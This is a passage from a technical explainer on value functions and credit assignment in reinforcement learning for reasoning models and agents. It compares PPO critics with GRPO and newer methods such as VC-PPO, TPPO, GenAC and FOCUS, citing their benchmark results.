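With λ = 0, each step gets only its own change in value, so the credit is only as accurate as the critic. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving R − V(sₜ). The critic serves only as a baseline, so its errors average out. Setting λ below 1 reduces the noise from later steps but lets the critic's errors bias the update.

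### A reward that fades with distance

GAE gives the final reward a weight of λⁿ for a token n places before the end. Many PPO programs set λ to 0.95 by default, which almost removes the reward after 100 tokens:

| Distance to the reward | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 tokens | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 tokens | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
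| 10,000 tokens | practically 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00005 |

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces the default to work on simulated robots and video games. Rewards there arrive throughout a run and their total is noisy, so reducing noise matters more than it does for a reasoning model, which gets a single reward at the end.

The small weight would do no harm if the critic were accurate, because V would drop as soon as a token ruined a solution, and the policy could learn from that drop without needing the result. At λ = 0.95 the weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so a token's advantage depends mostly on how V changes over the next few dozen tokens. The critic therefore has to lower V within a few sentences of a mistake.

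PPO normally uses the same λ to train the critic, which makes this less likely. The target for an early token then consists almost entirely of the critic's own estimates for slightly later tokens. Those estimates have to improve first, so information about the result spreads backward a short distance at a time. A game of backgammon lasts 50 or 60 moves, but a 10,000-token solution contains 500 stretches of 20 tokens. The policy also keeps changing while the critic learns.

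DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1. DeepSeek considered GRPO more practical because it doesn't require a second large network.

The comparison between PPO and GRPO may not isolate the effect of the critic, because the two methods also differ in how they penalize the policy for drifting from an earlier version of itself. PPO subtracts a small penalty at each token, and DeepSeek notes that the sum of these penalties may discourage long answers.

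### Text that the model may take back

DeepSeek also argues that a critic's task gets harder as solutions get longer. A reasoning model often checks its work, contradicts an earlier claim and starts again, so the first part of a solution may reveal little about the final answer.

This makes the value hard to estimate, though still well defined. After a slip such as 7 × 8 = 54, the critic has to predict whether *this policy* will correct the error, which requires more than knowing arithmetic.

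*Kimi k1.5 (2025)* raises a different objection, that even a perfect value function might discourage useful behavior. Suppose a model can take either a step that leads directly to the answer or one that contains an error. A perfect value function rates the second step lower, so training discourages it. But a model that makes the error, then notices and corrects it, has practiced trial and error, which it will need on harder problems. Moonshot therefore preferred to reward the whole solution based on its final answer. It offered this argument as a hypothesis and did not compare its approach with training that used a value function.

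The objection is weaker than it looks, because an accurate value function already includes the chance of recovery. Suppose a policy has a 0.7 chance of solving a problem. Half the time it takes a correct step, which raises the chance to 0.8, and half the time it makes an error. It notices the error three times out of four, which brings the chance back to 0.8, and otherwise always fails. The value right after the error is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A successful solution that includes the error then gets these advantages at λ = 0:

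- error: 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1
- noticing the error: 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2
- correct finish: 1 − 0.8 = +0.2

The value function gives the error a small penalty and the recovery a reward twice as large. The total is +0.3, the same as for a successful solution without the error.

Rewarding only the final answer discourages the error just as much, because an outcome reward also gives each step the right credit on average. It reinforces the error by 0.3 in each rollout that recovers and penalizes the error by 0.7 in each rollout that doesn't.

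The objection is still partly right. With an accurate critic, the policy would learn sooner that errors lower its expected reward, and a policy that makes fewer errors gets less practice at recovering from them. That could hurt performance on test problems so hard that errors are unavoidable. A noisier method might preserve the habit of recovery for longer, though only by accident.

An inaccurate critic is a more immediate danger. If the critic judges a step by whether it looks correct, it will underestimate solutions that the policy is likely to repair, and with λ below 1 this error doesn't cancel. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that happens to address Moonshot's concern. It gives every token in a successful rollout credit of the same sign and varies only the amount, so it never penalizes a wrong turn that the model recovered from.

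### How wrong are the critics?

In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the critic's error by comparing its estimates with how often the policy succeeded when restarted from the same points. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, PPO's critic was off by 0.11 on average. The group average that GRPO uses at every point in a solution was off by 0.15, so the critic was only modestly better than having no separate estimates within the solution.

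TD-Gammon chose moves well despite errors of about this size, because its errors were similar for similar positions. PPO's critic lacked this advantage. When Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well it ranked alternative next steps, it barely beat random choice.

Their method, VinePPO, drops the critic and estimates the value of each step as the success rate of several fresh continuations from it. This cut the average error to 0.03. The researchers left the rest of PPO unchanged and gave every method the same number of training rollouts, not counting the extra continuations. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on MATH and GSM8K, and reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. It also scored higher on test problems at the same training accuracy. Better value estimates can therefore help, at least for the short solutions models wrote in 2024.

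In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) later plotted a critic's estimates along longer solutions, of up to about 8,000 tokens. The curves for right and wrong solutions stayed close together until near the end, when the solution had almost reached its answer. At λ = 1, such a critic gives nearly every token in a solution the same credit, as GRPO does, but the credit shrinks near the end of a correct solution because V has already risen towards 1. A token's credit therefore depends more on its position than on what it contributes.

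SPPO therefore gives up on estimates within the solution. Its critic reads only the problem and predicts the chance of success, and every token gets R minus that prediction. The average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 48.1 | 58.1 |

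The lead over GRPO is small, but PPO did worse than a method that uses one estimate per problem. Its thousands of extra estimates therefore seem to have hurt its performance overall.

The curves in *SPPO* don't prove that the critic is wrong, because some solutions may remain undecided until late. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *TPPO* with a much larger measurement. They took rollouts from five stages of training an 8-billion-parameter model, marked nine points in each, and generated 128 continuations from every point, about 5.9 million in all. They checked whether the critic at least predicted the direction in which the chance of success moved from one point to the next.

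PPO's critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first stage and 45.9% at the last, no better than tossing a coin. In one solution, the false claim that an equation's only solution is x = 0 lowered the chance of success by 0.992, while the critic's estimate of that chance rose by 0.036.

Even a perfect critic would score well below 100% on this test. With 128 continuations, the standard error of a change can be as large as 0.06, so the measured direction of a small change is often random. But when the researchers trained an ordinary critic for a fixed policy and counted only changes larger than their noise, the critic still got the direction right 51.2% of the time.

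### Starting the critic properly

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance found that PPO's critic could harm training before it had learned anything. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which was trained to score finished answers and gives low scores to unfinished text. As a solution gets longer it looks more complete, so the critic's estimates rise even when the reasoning makes no progress. This biased the advantages upward, most of all for early tokens. The policy's answers became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell.

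Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes. The first is to train the critic before the policy. The researchers freeze the policy, have it generate solutions, and train the critic on them until its error levels off. With this pretraining, the answers no longer collapsed in length, which is evidence that value functions don't inherently discourage long reasoning. More pretraining wasn't always better. After 100 steps of policy training, the policy scored 30.1% on AIME problems with a critic pretrained for 100 steps, but 25.1% with one pretrained for 150.

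The second change is to use a separate λ for each network. The critic gets λ = 1, so it learns directly from final results. It can tolerate the noise because it averages over many examples. The policy gets a lower λ, because noisy updates harm it more. Using a 32-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the researchers obtained these AIME scores:

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
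| Ordinary PPO, λ = 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4% |

At λ = 0.99, a token 1,000 places from the end gets almost all its credit from the critic's estimates. That setting beat λ = 1 by 12.5 points, so this critic apparently provided useful information within long solutions. The result also suggests why DeepSeek found λ = 1 best. If a trainer uses one λ for both the critic and the policy, raising it to 1 helps the critic learn but makes the policy's updates noisier.

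Yuan and colleagues argue mathematically that training the critic with a different λ from the policy's adds no bias to the policy's update. Their derivation removes only the baseline, V(sₜ). When the policy's λ is below 1, the critic's later estimates remain in the formula, so an inaccurate critic still biases the update. This is why the method depends on good pretraining.

With twice the token limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with each method. VC-PPO averaged 50.4% on six mathematics benchmarks and GRPO 50.2%. VC-PPO learned faster at first, but its lead faded.

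VAPO, a later recipe by several of the same ByteDance researchers, makes λ depend on the length of the rollout. A fixed λ of 0.95 reaches about 20 tokens ahead, which is 10% of a 200-token solution but only 0.2% of a 10,000-token one. Reaching 10% of the longer solution would mean dividing 1 − λ by 50, from 0.05 to 0.001, which raises λ to 0.999.

### Adding up changes in value

An ordinary critic estimates the value at each token separately, so neighbouring estimates can differ for no good reason. TPPO's critic instead outputs an adjustment at each token, and the value is the sum of the adjustments so far, converted to a probability.

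The method follows from Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in light of new evidence. Here the next token is the evidence. If V is the chance of success, the odds of success are V/(1 − V), and each token multiplies them by

P(token | the solution will succeed) / P(token | the solution will fail)

Suppose the chance of success is 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3. If the next token is three times as common in solutions that fail as in solutions that succeed, the odds drop to 2 to 9 and the chance to 0.18. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a critic can represent the value as a running total. The critic learns from the same final results as before and needs no extra rollouts.

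For a fixed policy, TPPO's critic got the direction of the larger changes right 53.9% of the time, up from 51.2%. The policies improved much more than this small difference would suggest. These are their average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| VAPO | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| SPPO | 35.6 | 38.0 |
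| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

Better knowledge of direction probably explains only part of the gain. TPPO's estimates were also closer to the truth at every position tested, which gives a better baseline even at λ = 1. An ordinary critic with a different loss function and estimates kept between 0 and 1 also beat plain PPO, though by less, so some of the improvement came from those changes. VAPO did no better than PPO on average here, but its developers designed it for long reasoning, and Wang and colleagues ran it themselves with solutions of at most 8,192 tokens.

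### Letting the critic think

Shan and colleagues suspect that an ordinary critic has too little computation to predict whether a half-finished solution will work. The critic makes this prediction in a single pass through the network, but an accurate prediction can require carrying out much of the remaining reasoning. They cite a theoretical result that some value functions need more sequential computation than any fixed-depth network is believed to provide. That result concerns specially constructed problems, so it shows the difficulty is possible but doesn't establish that it occurs in school mathematics.

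Their experiment is closer to practice. They froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. The largest critics were hardly more accurate than the smallest, and the error varied sharply between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

In their method, GenAC, the critic writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the trainer divides by 10. The instructions include the policy's size and its recent average success rate. The critic first imitates reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5, and then learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

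1 − (R − v)²

where v is its prediction and R is the actual result. A critic earns the most on average by predicting the true chance of success.

With this method, larger critics did become more accurate. The researchers also had critics pick the best of several next steps, using many continuations from each to determine the right choice:

| Number of steps to choose from | Random choice | Ordinary critic | GenAC's critic |
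|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The trained 8-billion-parameter critic had a mean squared error of 0.051, while GPT-5, given the same instructions, had an error of 0.129. GPT-5 is surely better at mathematics, but it had not learned which problems this particular policy tends to get wrong.

The better critic produced a modestly better policy. GenAC averaged 51.9% on the six benchmarks, 1.5 points above VC-PPO and 1.7 above GRPO. Most of the lead over VC-PPO came from two small sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, but GenAC stayed ahead of both methods when Shan and colleagues repeated the runs. Each training iteration required about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO iteration.

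A trainer can also estimate values without a separate critic. *OPPO* compares the probability a model assigns to each token with and without the correct answer in its prompt, and adds up the evidence as TPPO does. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, use the policy's own token scores as value estimates and require them to agree with the result over the whole rollout, which avoids passing the reward back token by token. Their method beat GRPO by 1.3 points on average. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes both value-based methods and credit assignment by bootstrapping as largely unexplored for language models.

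### What Go provides and text does not

A Go position contains nearly everything that matters for the rest of the game, so two games that reach the same position by different routes have essentially the same value from there. The stones also largely show who is ahead. A reasoning model's state is the whole text so far, including abandoned attempts. The same text almost never occurs twice, and the critic usually has no access to the right answer. Small differences in the text can also be decisive. In one solution, a single false claim about x = 0 turned almost certain success into almost certain failure, whereas the chance of winning at backgammon changes smoothly.

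A Go player chooses from at most 361 points for the next stone. A language model chooses from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more, but the practical difference is smaller than these counts suggest because the policy gives most tokens almost no probability. The length of a solution may matter more. If the chance of success rises from 0.4 to 1 over 150 moves, the average change is 0.004 per move. The same rise over 10,000 tokens averages 0.00006 per token, far below the error of any critic described here. Some researchers therefore estimate values for whole steps or longer segments.

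The amount of data per problem differs even more. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games all started from the same empty board, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts were spread over many questions, with an average of about 26 per question (1.6 passes through the questions, with 16 rollouts each time). A critic would have had to learn mostly from what different questions have in common. However, a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about mathematics and code, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network started from random weights.

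The Go programs used search to improve their own training data, and DeepSeek tried to do the same for reasoning. It had the model divide its answers into marked steps, and used Monte Carlo tree search with a pretrained value model to explore different continuations. DeepSeek then trained both the policy and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the cycle, as in AlphaGo Zero.

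DeepSeek had to limit how far its search could expand from each point because the number of possible continuations grows so fast, and the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The value model also guided every step, so its errors affected everything the search produced, and DeepSeek could not make it accurate enough for repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving the results. AlphaGo Zero's search could reach finished games, which the rules score exactly, even while its value network was useless. A search through text gets an exact score only from a finished answer, which may be thousands of tokens away, and until then it relies on the value model. DeepSeek found that search with a pretrained value model could improve a model's answers, but repeated rounds did not reproduce AlphaGo's steady progress.

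## When is a learned value function worth its cost?

Critics for language models are often inaccurate, but even a mediocre critic can be worth training if it improves the policy more than spending the same computation on extra rollouts would. Rollouts take fairly little computation for a mathematics problem that needs only a few thousand tokens, and most developers dropped the critic and compared rollouts in groups. In 2026, as developers trained more models to work as agents, whose rollouts take far more computation, several returned to PPO, which uses a critic.

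### Why long agent tasks revived critics

In each turn, an agent issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. The survey by Zhang cites software-repair agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, with only one reward at the end. Each attempt also needs a sandbox, an isolated computer on which the agent can run commands. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal. A single batch of 512 attempts used hundreds of sandbox-hours.

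When attempts are this resource-intensive, GRPO's groups become a burden. On hard tasks, every attempt fails in many groups, and those groups produce no update. Groups also reduce the number of tasks in a batch, since 512 attempts can cover 512 tasks with a critic but only 32 with groups of 16. And a group isn't complete until its slowest attempt ends. Tencent's trainer avoids such waits by starting 560 attempts and cancelling those still running once 512 have finished, but doing this with GRPO would leave many groups incomplete. Cancelling attempts also has a drawback of its own, because the cancelled ones are often at the hardest tasks.

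The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent from the KwaiKAT team, adds a practical difficulty with comparing samples in groups. The software around an agent often summarizes a long history or hands part of the job to a second agent. One session then produces several training samples that share a result but begin with different text, so it is unclear which samples to group together. PPO needs no group because it calculates an advantage for each token. The team also wanted to penalize a single faulty tool call without penalizing the whole session.

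These are good reasons to try a critic, but they don't show that it produces a better agent.

### Noise that averages out and bias that doesn't

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models, with between 4 and 65,536 rollouts per update. They explain the results by two kinds of error in an update. The first is noise from which rollouts happen to be in the batch. Doubling the batch size halves the variance of this noise. The second is bias from bootstrapping. If the critic overrates a certain kind of step, it does so in every rollout, so a larger batch does not remove the error.

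Their analysis concerns only the direction of an update, because the optimizers that developers normally use make its length matter little. The *alignment* c is the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true policy gradient, so c = 1 means that the two point the same way. The *noise scale* ν is the variance of a single rollout's estimate divided by the squared length of the average update. With B rollouts in the batch, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is roughly

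c / √(1 + ν/B)

As B grows, the cosine approaches c and can't exceed it. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. A PPO trainer that bootstraps heavily has c = 0.8 and ν = 200, and one that bootstraps lightly has c = 0.95 and ν = 400:

| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

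With these invented numbers, GRPO overtakes the heavy version at about 1,200 rollouts and the light one at about 5,200.

Longer tasks should move these crossover points to larger batches. Every action adds randomness to the update, while the reward stays between 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues prove that the variance then grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. They measured the noise scale in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions per rollout to 4,032 with 200, so GRPO would need a batch 28 times as large to keep the same ratio of noise to signal. The formula predicted the measured cosines in HalfCheetah with a typical error of 0.003.

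### When GRPO catches up

Wei and colleagues gave GRPO and PPO the same total number of rollouts and the same rule for turning advantages into updates. GRPO used up to 16 rollouts per task, and PPO used one. For PPO, they adjusted λ to the rollout length so that the actual result kept a minimum weight in the credit for the first action. They tried minimum weights of almost zero, 14% and 51%.

The control tasks followed the predicted pattern. In Pendulum, where a program swings up a pole and balances it, GRPO beat the most heavily bootstrapped PPO at every batch size when rollouts had 5 actions. With 25 actions, GRPO needed 256 rollouts per update to beat it, and with 200 actions it needed 65,536. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, the two lightly bootstrapped versions of PPO still beat GRPO at 65,536 rollouts per update.

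For the terminal tasks, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 200 updates, with up to 64 turns per attempt. Hidden tests on the final state of the machine determined the reward. The average scores on two benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 18.0, were:

| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, 14% minimum weight | PPO, 51% minimum weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
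| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led by up to 5.9 points with the two smaller batches, and all three methods tied at 2,048.

PPO's lead over GRPO was smaller in mathematics, where a 3-billion-parameter model wrote solutions of at most 4,096 tokens. The best version of PPO led by 2.7 points with 4 rollouts per update and by 1.9 with 16. With 1,024 rollouts, GRPO scored 48.3, level with the lightly bootstrapped versions of PPO and two points ahead of the heavily bootstrapped one. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with 512 rollouts per step. These results suggest that the two methods would differ little at that size, though DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions were much longer.

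Wei and colleagues also ran PPO without bootstrapping in the control tasks, by setting λ to 1. Its scores were within 0.004 of those for the lightest bootstrapping, on a scale from 0 to 1. The critic must therefore have helped mainly as a baseline that updates as the rollout proceeds. Late in a failing attempt, a good critic already predicts a value near zero, so the result minus the prediction is also near zero and the last actions add little noise. GRPO penalizes those actions as heavily as the mistake that caused the failure.

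### Counting GPU-hours

PPO's critic adds computation to every rollout, so comparing PPO with GRPO at an equal number of rollouts favors PPO. Wei and colleagues therefore also estimated how many graphics processor (GPU) hours each run would take. With 128 rollouts per update, PPO scored 33.8 on the terminal tasks in 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 rollouts per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9. At 2,048 rollouts per update, PPO no longer needed fewer rollouts than GRPO, and GRPO matched PPO's score with 18–29% less compute.

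The figure of 91 GPU-hours excludes the time spent training the critic before the policy. That took about 50 GPU-hours and was shared across all the PPO terminal runs. A single run with its own critic training would take about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's 342. The estimates also exclude the processors that run the sandboxes. Sandbox processing grows with the number of rollouts, so including it would favour PPO further at small budgets.

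The terminal results come from one training run for each combination of method and batch size. The published error margins reflect repeated tests of the same trained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. Four comparisons at the two smaller batch sizes all favour PPO, but they share only two GRPO runs. The mathematics results show the same trend and come from three runs each. Wei and colleagues used one starting model in each language-model setting. They tested their account of noise and bias against measured gradients only in the control tasks, so it may not explain the language-model results.

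Some of PPO's lead may also come from training on more tasks. With 128 rollouts per update in groups of 16, GRPO trains on 8 tasks per update, or at most 1,600 over the run. PPO samples a task for each rollout, so its 25,600 rollouts are enough to go through the collection of 14,101 tasks nearly twice. GRPO needs 2,048 rollouts per update to sample tasks as often, and it caught up with PPO at that size. This wider coverage is an advantage of having a critic, but it doesn't come from identifying the steps that mattered.

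### Tencent's abandoned GRPO run

Before choosing PPO, Yang and colleagues tried GRPO with the same tasks, reward and hardware budget. GRPO's average reward fluctuated without rising. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks, the GRPO model solved 46 tasks at both step 10 and step 20. The finished PPO model solved 57 (64.0%).

The 11-task gap is between GRPO after 20 steps and PPO after 110. PPO solved 50 tasks at step 10 and between 49 and 51 from step 20 to step 60, then improved again. At equal steps, PPO therefore led by three to five tasks, and repeated tests of the same model can differ by about three. GRPO might also have improved later, but Yang and colleagues report no scores for it after step 20.

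Yang and colleagues also used a reward that gave partial credit. An attempt earned the number of tests it passed divided by 20, whatever the total for that task, so passing 10 of 20 tests earned 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earned 0.1. Failed attempts at the same task could therefore earn different rewards, which weakens the argument that GRPO gets no signal when every attempt fails. An earlier PPO run with a binary reward improved only from 43.8% to 47.2%, but it also used different tasks and a weaker starting model. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the reward from the other changes.

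Training the critic first made it much more accurate. *Explained variance* measures how much of the variation in results a critic accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant guess and negative if subtracting the prediction adds noise. Without a warm-up, the critic's explained variance started at −33.6 and was below zero for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. After a warm-up on 14,601 other tasks, the explained variance of the critic in the main run stayed above zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

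A critic may have a high explained variance even if it can't identify good steps. In the main run, tasks with more tests could give higher rewards, so a critic could predict much of the variation from the task description alone. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues made the critic accurate sooner by raising its learning rate, but the policy's reward stayed flat.

### A critic that can read the tests

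Because trainers discard the critic after training, they can give it information that the policy will never have. In Wei and colleagues' terminal runs, the critic received the grading tests and a description of the target state. In mathematics, it received the reference answer and a worked solution. This information does not change the goal of training if it is fixed before the attempt begins.

A critic can use information about partial success without making it part of the reward. The brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests and then ran out of time would receive 0.84 under a pass-rate reward. An accurate critic with access to the tests would estimate its chance of full success as near zero, because the approach is too slow for the largest inputs, even though most tests pass. For a half-finished program with the right algorithm and one remaining bug, it might estimate 0.6. A step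 that brings the program to that point gets credit for raising the estimate, while the final reward remains 1 for passing everything and 0 otherwise. KataGo's ownership targets similarly improved its network's evaluation of a game without changing what counted as winning.

The evidence that giving a critic extra inputs produces better policies is weak so far. In mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained critics with and without the reference solution. At the last token, the explained variance was 0.97 with the solution and 0.53 without it, but near the start of a response the two critics were almost equally accurate. The trained policies' average test scores differed by at most 0.3 points. Better estimates at the last token may have hardly helped because the policy has already made its decisions by then. Access to tests could help a terminal agent's critic more, because tests can reveal progress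 halfway through a task, but Wei and colleagues made this comparison only in mathematics.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that when the critic received the reference answer, the training reward rose faster and the critic explained more of the variance. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME also rose faster but peaked earlier, which suggests that the policy overfitted its small set of training problems.

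A trainer can also rely less on the critic. Venkatraman and colleagues mix the critic's estimate with a group-based one, in proportions that depend on the critic's accuracy.

The KwaiKAT team goes further and lets the critic use hindsight. Its inputs may include the test results for the finished program, the final reward and the turns after the one it is judging. All of these depend on what the policy did, so they break the condition that makes extra information harmless. If the critic knew the final reward and predicted it perfectly, every advantage would be zero. With an imperfect critic, the updates would consist of its errors. The team presents hindsight as a way to reduce noise and doesn't address this problem in its account of the critic.

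KAT-Coder's training also includes partial credit in the reward. The largest part of its reward requires every test to pass, but failed attempts earn smaller amounts for finding the right files and for passing some tests.

### Extra rollouts where the critic is wrong

Another way to improve a critic is to check its estimates against real outcomes. VinePPO (Kazemnejad and colleagues) replaces the critic with fresh continuations from each step, which takes too much compute when a continuation lasts dozens of turns. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) keeps the critic and runs extra continuations only where they should reduce its error most.

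Their agents periodically replace a long history with a summary, and *FOCUS* estimates a value at each of these points. In the simplest case, it combines the critic's estimate V with the results of n continuations:

(V + sum of the n results) / (1 + n)

If the critic estimates 0.6 and two continuations fail, the refined value is 0.6/3 = 0.2. The credit for the text between two summaries is the change in refined value, and the critic then trains on the new evidence.

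The method decides where to run the next continuation by estimating how much one more result would reduce the squared error. Suppose the critic rates two points at 0.9, and the first continuation from one fails while the first from the other succeeds. By Jiang and colleagues' formula, the point with the failure gets more than 15 times the priority of the other. Uncertain points also get some priority, even if the critic has not yet made a clear mistake there.

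Jiang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with each method and gave all three the same generation budget per step, including the extra continuations:

| Task | GRPO | VinePPO | *FOCUS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering hard questions by searching documents (BrowseComp-Plus) | 48.2% | 46.6% | 55.4% |
| Applying laws and airline rules to cases (DeonticBench) | 52.4% | 49.4% | 56.5% |
| Finding the file to change in a code project (LocBench) | 70.1% | 67.8% | 72.4% |

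VinePPO had beaten GRPO on short mathematics problems when its extra continuations didn't count towards the budget. In this comparison they did count, and VinePPO came last on all three tasks. With *FOCUS*, placing the continuations well mattered as much as having them. Choosing the points at random reduced its DeonticBench score from 56.5% to 52.7%, about the same as GRPO's.

The 90% confidence intervals for the lead over GRPO run from 2.4 to 12.1 points on BrowseComp-Plus and from 0.6 to 7.7 on DeonticBench. The interval includes zero on LocBench and for a 27-billion-parameter model on DeonticBench. The main experiments don't include ordinary PPO, so they can't show how much of the gain a plain critic would have achieved.

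Agents trained with GRPO also made far fewer tool calls late in training. They increasingly submitted an answer right after a summary, even when they still had documents to read. Jiang and colleagues suspect that GRPO reinforces this behavior because when an early submission happens to be correct, everything in the rollout gets full credit. Agents trained with *FOCUS* kept calling tools at about the original rate.

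### A critic that ruined the policy

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on longer tasks in *Agentic ESOpt*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. The model could fill at most one cell per turn and received a reward only at the end. Besides PPO and GRPO, they tested an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to all the model's weights, scores each altered copy on whole puzzles and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. This method assigns credit to changes in the weights, so it doesn't require estimating which turn mattered.

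| Method | 5 empty cells | 10 empty cells | 15 empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, narrower sampling | 80.2% | 44.8% | 30.2% |
| GRPO, wider sampling | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| Evolution strategy | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

PPO did best on puzzles with 5 cells but trailed the better GRPO run on puzzles with 10. It solved none of the puzzles with 15 cells, although the untrained model solved one in ten of them. Zheng and colleagues explain that the reward came only at the end, so the critic never learned reliable values and its advantages were useless for assigning credit.

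Each test set had only 32 puzzles, so PPO's lead with 5 cells amounts to less than two puzzles. With 10 cells, the gap between PPO and the better GRPO run was 11 points, but changing only the sampling settings shifted GRPO's score by 23 points. PPO's collapse with 15 cells is too large for the small test set to explain, but it may reflect one failed run more than a general limit of PPO.

### What could reconcile the results

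The critic's limited training experience is a more likely explanation for the Sudoku collapse than the number of turns. Turn count can't explain it alone, because PPO worked well for Wei and colleagues' terminal agents, which averaged 26 to 30 turns per attempt. Before training the policy on terminal tasks, Wei and colleagues trained its critic on 16,000 attempts from a collection of more than 14,000 tasks. Zheng and colleagues had 32 training puzzles for each difficulty. At the initial success rate of about 10%, one attempt at each of the hardest puzzles would produce about three successes. A critic could memorize so few puzzles, as AlphaGo's first value network memorized games, or it could learn to predict failure everywhere. If it predicted failure everywhere, its small random errors would determine much of the credit. Many PPO trainers would magnify those errors by rescaling advantages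 to a standard size.

The results on language models are also easier to explain if an ordinary critic mostly substitutes for GRPO's group. *Hista and Numca* reports that PPO's critics degenerate towards a coarse group average, with little information about individual steps. Such a critic can't identify the decisive command in a long session, but it supplies a baseline from a single attempt, whereas GRPO needs several attempts at the same task. That baseline is valuable when rollouts are scarce but redundant when they are plentiful, which matches Wei and colleagues' crossover. This interpretation also fits the small effect of reference solutions in mathematics. The gains from *FOCUS* suggest that better estimates within a rollout can improve training further, at least when real continuations correct the critic.

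Faults in the training environment may affect results more than the choice between PPO and GRPO. When early runs crashed or improved slowly, the KwaiKAT team first blamed the training algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. The team later found that about 16% of early attempts contained a sandbox failure, such as a timeout or a wrong test result. Reducing errors in the sandbox's feedback to below 2% made training collapses about ten times rarer. A comparison of PPO and GRPO in unreliable sandboxes could easily end up measuring which method better tolerates false rewards.

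Critics may also come to need fewer resources. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando Ceron and colleagues propose much smaller critics, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* describes a baseline that uses the policy's internal activations instead of a separate network. Shan and colleagues found that large ordinary critics were hardly more accurate than small ones, so a small critic might lose little accuracy. It would also reduce the 18–29% saving that made GRPO the better choice for large batches.

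## What can be done when nearly every attempt fails?

A critic can help a policy learn more from rare successes, but it can't produce them. If a policy never solves a problem, the reward is always 0, an accurate critic predicts 0 from every point, and every advantage is 0. Developers can give credit for less than a full solution, for instance by starting with pass-rate rewards or using a PRM to find the first mistake, but this changes what the reward measures. They can also keep the binary reward and change which problems the policy attempts, how often it tries them, or where each attempt starts. Another option is to use a teacher model to give feedback on every token.

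### Discarding uninformative groups

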